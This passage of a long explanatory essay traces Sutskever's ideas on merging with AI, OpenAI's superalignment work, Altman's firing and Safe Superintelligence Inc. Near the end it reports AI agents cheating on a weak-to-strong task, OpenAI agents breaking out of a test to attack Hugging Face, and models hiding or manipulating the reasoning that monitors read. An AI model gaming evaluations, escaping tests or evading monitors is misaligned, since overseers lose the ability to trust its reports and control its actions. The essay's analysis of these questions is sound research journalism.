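Her worry about the amount of change is harder to dismiss. In an opinion piece reported by The Next Web (2019), she accepted that chips could augment intelligence but wrote that "there will be a point at which you end your life." People already survive enormous changes. A surgeon of fifty is still the same person she was at six, though she has few of the same beliefs or skills. But she changed over decades, trying some ideas and rejecting others. If someone gained an AI's understanding of everything from tax law to medicine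 overnight, hardly any of their reasons for acting might be ones they had the day before. Slowing the process down would help to preserve the person, but it would also leave them behind the AI for longer, when the point of merging was to keep up.

Some people may accept a great deal of change from merging with AI as long as humans have descendants. Altman wrote that people would be the first species to design their own descendants, and in 2023 Sutskever told Patel that he hoped many descendants of human beings would live happy and free lives in the distant future. But merging would then be a way to produce successors, and the people alive now would not take part in it.

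### How free the choice would be

Even people who were sure they would survive merging with AI might do it only because refusing would put them at too great a disadvantage. Schneider told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that people might feel pressure to get implants to stay competitive at work or in college. She feared "a vast intellectual gulf" between the enhanced and everyone else if only an elite had them. She wanted enhancement to be truly optional.

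Sutskever's own argument makes this worry more serious, because if competition pushes unmerged people out of decision-making, it will also push them towards merging. Musk described another source of pressure. He said that two people with implants could communicate very quickly, but only with each other, since nobody else could absorb the signals fast enough. Each new implant would make life a little more awkward for people without one, much as it became awkward not to own a phone.

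Musk told Axios that he wanted to democratise intelligence so that nobody has a monopoly on it. Cheap implants would narrow the gap between rich and poor, but they wouldn't help a woman who refuses one for religious reasons, and might leave her more isolated. An AI would still send her reports, and she would now depend on merged people as well as machines to treat her decently.

In October 2023, Sutskever acknowledged that most people might never follow the daring people who merged with AI first. That is hard to reconcile with his later claim that merging would produce a lasting balance, because everyone who declined would still be outside it. A society could guarantee them an income and a real say in politics. But if it could maintain that guarantee indefinitely, it would have much less need for anyone to merge.

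### What implants can do, and who wants them

*The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE, describes Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. An accident in 2016 left him paralysed from the neck down, and he had to operate a computer with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes read the activity of nearby neurons and send it wirelessly to a computer. Arbaugh can now move a cursor and play chess or video games by thinking about what he wants to do.

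Vance overstates things when he writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". The implant sends his intentions to a computer, but any information from the computer still reaches him through his eyes and ears. Sutskever's proposal depends on sending information into the brain. The closest thing in Neuralink's plans is Blindsight, a device meant to give blind people some vision by stimulating the visual cortex. Musk told Fridman that its pictures would be low resolution at first. Sending someone an understanding of a trade negotiation would be much harder than sending a coarse picture, and nobody knows what pattern of stimulation would do it.

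When Musk spoke to Fridman in August 2024, Neuralink had implanted its device in two people and hoped to reach ten by the end of the year. Musk said Arbaugh had doubled the previous speed record for such devices with only about 10 to 15% of his electrodes working. He said around 400 electrodes were giving signals in the second patient. He thought implants might reach a megabit per second within about five years, which would be faster than anyone can speak or type. He wanted to begin with patients because surgery always carries some risk and they have the most to gain. He would consider offering the device to healthy people only after thousands of people had used it safely for years.

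Arbaugh is in some ways the daring volunteer Sutskever had in mind. He loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, and his main worry about the operation was what it would do to his mother if it went wrong. But he also stood to regain abilities he had lost eight years earlier, so his decision is only weak evidence of whether healthy people would have brain surgery to think along with an AI.

At a press dinner in August 2025, Sam Altman said he "would definitely not sew something to my brain", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*. He is now backing a gentler method. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was investing in a new brain–computer interface laboratory, which Altman had co-founded in a personal capacity. Mikhail Shapiro, another co-founder, thinks it is easier to introduce genes that make cells respond to ultrasound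 than to insert electrodes into the brain. Ultrasound can also image the brain at much greater depths than today's electrodes reach, which is only a few millimetres, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*.

If this works, far more people might be willing to try it, although some will find altering their brain cells no more appealing than surgery. But Altman said at the same dinner that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and that perhaps he wanted the device to be "read-only". With such a device, the person in Sutskever's example could tell the AI to keep going without typing, but would not understand what it was doing any better.

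## What became of the project, and Sutskever's move to Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Sutskever had stopped coming to work by the time OpenAI's superalignment team published its main result in December 2023. The paper addressed whether people could supervise an AI much smarter than themselves, a question he and Leike had raised in July. Nobody could test that directly, so the team used a weak AI model in place of the people and a stronger one in place of the superintelligence.

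### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), including Sutskever and Leike, used a small model about as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to train GPT-4, the company's best model at the time. They trained the small model on questions with correct answers, then had it label new questions, which it did with many mistakes. They trained GPT-4 on those labels alone. To find out how well GPT-4 could have done with error-free labels, they also trained a copy of it on the correct answers.

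GPT-4 could simply have learned to copy its teacher's mistakes. The researchers hoped that it already had a good idea of the right answers from the vast amount of text in its original training, so that even poor labels would be enough to show it which task to do. When a student does better than its teacher in this way, they call it weak-to-strong generalization. They measured it by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

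share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, and GPT-4 gets 90% right after training on the correct answers. If GPT-4 gets 75% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap.

The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, covering topics such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about 25% of the gap when taught by the smallest teacher. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers but over 40% when the teacher was close to them in size. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, students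 usually recovered only about 10%, and an extra round of training on the conversations added 10 to 20 percentage points.

That last result matters most because reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on a model that makes this prediction. The result supports the doubts Sutskever and Leike had raised about the method in July.

Burns and colleagues also tested the July plan's idea of a chain, in which a small model teaches a medium one, which teaches a larger one, and so on. This helped with chess but made little difference on the language questions and none in predicting preferences.

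The experiment was probably easier than the real problem. GPT-4's training data included a lot of writing by people who were better at these tasks than its teacher, but nobody has written superhuman answers for a superintelligence to learn from. A superintelligence trained on human writing would also be very good at predicting what its supervisors would say, so it might learn to repeat their errors. GPT-4 had not been trained to imitate small models in this way. Burns and colleagues pointed out both differences themselves. GPT-4 also had no reason to deceive anyone, while a model that aimed to pass its training could give good answers only until it was in use.

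### AI agents take up the problem

Leike later moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and helped give the same problem to AI agents there. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on the preference task. With a small open model as the student and a smaller one as the teacher, they recovered 23% of the gap. The team then gave the task to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days and about $18,000, they had recovered 97%.

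The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Their second-best method worked in maths but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Some of the agents cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and had the student choose it and ignore the teacher. Another was supposed to get the student to judge whether programs worked, but ran the programs itself and read off the results. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries.

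This is the closest thing so far to the automated alignment researcher of the 2023 plan, and the speed is impressive. But the agents could submit their work as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers. People supervising a superintelligence won't have such a server, and Anthropic says it chose this problem partly because success could be measured objectively.

A follow-up in August 2026 came closer to what the plan needed, which was for a weaker AI to align a stronger one. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on safety tests, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Those tests cover only failures that researchers already know how to measure, and Anthropic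 did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Sutskever voted for the firing and told Altman the news. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, but hundreds of them threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Three days after the firing, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board.

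Many people concluded that Sutskever had acted out of fear for safety. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* still gave this version in August 2026, describing an ideological clash in which Sutskever wanted to hold the models back and Altman wanted profit. Sutskever has given a rather different account under oath.

In a deposition on 1 October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the board's independent directors. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another, and Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* adds that Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. At the trial, on 11 May 2026,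 he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) attributes his vote to concerns about Altman's truthfulness and management style.

Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he included the creation of safe AGI among those goals. But that is a complaint about dishonest management, which would damage almost any project. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made a more specific accusation. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO*). Sutskever's memo seems to contain the same story. In his deposition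 he said that he had heard it from Murati, had not asked the lawyer concerned, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

His behaviour after the firing also fits badly with the popular version. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* quotes him as saying he changed sides because he thought "the company would be destroyed" otherwise. He disagreed when another director, Helen Toner, told executives that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. He also opposed a merger with Anthropic that the remaining directors were exploring, although Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to build safer AI. Someone who mainly wanted to slow OpenAI down might have welcomed either the collapse or the merger.

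None of this rules out concern about safety as a motive. Sutskever was testifying years after the events, with a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, and people often act for several reasons. He also said in the deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good at wielding power, and that choosing such a person will be like choosing between politicians. If he already thought so in 2023, Altman's honesty would itself have been a safety question. The jury sided with OpenAI later in May 2026, but the verdict doesn't help settle Sutskever's motives. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about the for-profit plans and sued too late.

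### The end of the superalignment team

Sutskever formally left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike announced his resignation the same week, and the company then disbanded their team of about 25 people and moved its remaining members to other work.

Leike gave his reasons publicly, writing that safety "processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes struggling for computing power. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They all said the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%. Leaders also routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

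The pledge was vague enough to make this easy. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% at first with most of it in the last year. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 without breaking the pledge. But OpenAI then dissolved the team, so the team could not receive the rest.

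Sutskever's failed move against Altman may explain only part of the shortage. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse afterwards, and that the team had lost the one member with enough influence to argue for more chips. But another said the team had been short from the beginning.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and described a different approach, with rigorous testing of each new model and "a very tight feedback loop". They had some reason to prefer this, since researchers can learn a lot from existing models. But the superalignment team was created to prepare for systems that people couldn't evaluate that way.

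When lawyers asked Sutskever why he had left, he told them, "I had a big new vision", and said it suited a new company better. He didn't repeat Leike's criticisms.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) on 19 June 2024. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. In its founding statement, SSI called superintelligence "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024). It described this as a straight shot, meaning that it would build superintelligence without selling lesser products first.

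The founders said they would "approach safety and capabilities in tandem" (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever launches startup to develop ‘safe superintelligence’* (2024)). They wanted to advance as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever said they meant safe "like nuclear safety", not like "trust and safety", internet companies' term for policing what users post (GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*).

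Much of this comes from 2023. Sutskever was still aiming at superintelligence rather than AGI, still treated safety as a technical problem, and had compared alignment to building a reactor that won't melt down. But OpenAI had published a first goal, a deadline and a share of its computing power, however badly it kept to them, and SSI has published none of these. It hasn't explained how it would make an AI care about people, what tests a system would have to pass, or who would decide that it had passed them. Nuclear engineers have regulators and a public record of accidents to learn from, but SSI has given outsiders no way to check whether it meets the standard that the reactor comparison implies.

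The new company removed one cause of the old team's trouble, because it has no popular chatbot competing with its research for chips. It still has to divide those chips between making its AI more capable and making it safe. If the two kinds of work are inseparable, a fixed share for safety would make little sense. But it would also be hard for anyone, perhaps including the founders, to notice if safety work was falling behind.

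Investors didn't seem to mind the secrecy. SSI raised its first $1 billion in 2024 (ITPro's *OpenAI's former chief scientist just raised $1bn for a new firm*). Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup* that by February 2025 it was seeking at least another $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion. In May 2026 Calcalist put the total raised at more than $3 billion and the valuation at $32 billion. Three months later, Globes put the total at $7 billion.

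Gross left in the summer of 2025 to join Meta, and Sutskever replaced him as chief executive. Sutskever told Patel that Meta had offered to buy the company and that he had refused.

In the same conversation, in November 2025, he said he now thought it more important to release AI gradually and early, because people find it hard to imagine a very powerful AI and need to see one. He also said that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safe largely because people used them, then found and corrected their faults. He hadn't given up the straight shot, but said that even if he took it, he would release the result in stages.

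This brought him closer to what Altman and Brockman had said when Leike resigned. The change is sensible, and it weakens the case for a company that works in private until it has a superintelligence. But the comparison with aeroplanes has a limit. Investigators can learn from a crash because it leaves the rest of the world intact, and Sutskever has warned for years that a rogue superintelligence might not leave the world intact.

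In July 2026, SSI got access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new generation of AI hardware (SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026)). In August there were rumours of a first model, which the forecasting company FutureSearch traced to a remark by the investor Gavin Baker on a podcast. FutureSearch noted that SSI had "no model, no product, no paper", and gave an 8% chance that the company would release or announce anything in 2026. By early December there was still no sign of a launch.

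### Where the 2023 goal stands

OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core problems of superalignment, and Sutskever and Leike planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher. The company still wants an automated researcher, but its target date is now March 2028, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. That is eight months after the original deadline for the whole project. The new system would do AI research in general, with alignment as one of its tasks.

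OpenAI says it has already built the equivalent of a research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction. In mid-August 2026 its agents were putting in 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person, or about three quarters of the total effort. Leike had hoped for at least 99%. A person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents between four and eight hours.

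In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, described the state of alignment much as Sutskever had. Pachocki distinguishes between getting an AI to pursue the goal people give it and getting it to hold good values in situations nobody foresaw. He thinks the second problem matters more in the long run, and wants an AI to act with honesty, integrity and "love for humanity".

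He doesn't think either of the main training methods ensures this. Companies can reward good behaviour, but the lesson may not carry over to new situations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. They followed a rule against manipulating people, but did other things that clearly went against what they had learned elsewhere. Companies can also train a model on examples that encourage good values, but if they then push it hard enough to achieve difficult goals, it may learn to adjust its principles to suit those goals.

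Pachocki therefore puts great weight on checking what a model has learned, and he reports that this is getting harder. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic relied on the same kind of check in its August experiment. It found attempts at cheating in 39 of about 1,600 records of its agents' work, and thought it had caught most of them only because the agents still tended to reveal such attempts in their reasoning.

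Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards, and wanted governments or outside auditors to enforce them. But he also saw a strong argument for training smarter models quickly, because people will need them to defend against other dangerous AIs. Kahn calls this argument circular, but it isn't quite, because an aligned AI could help stop someone else's rogue one. OpenAI would first have to know that its own AI was aligned.
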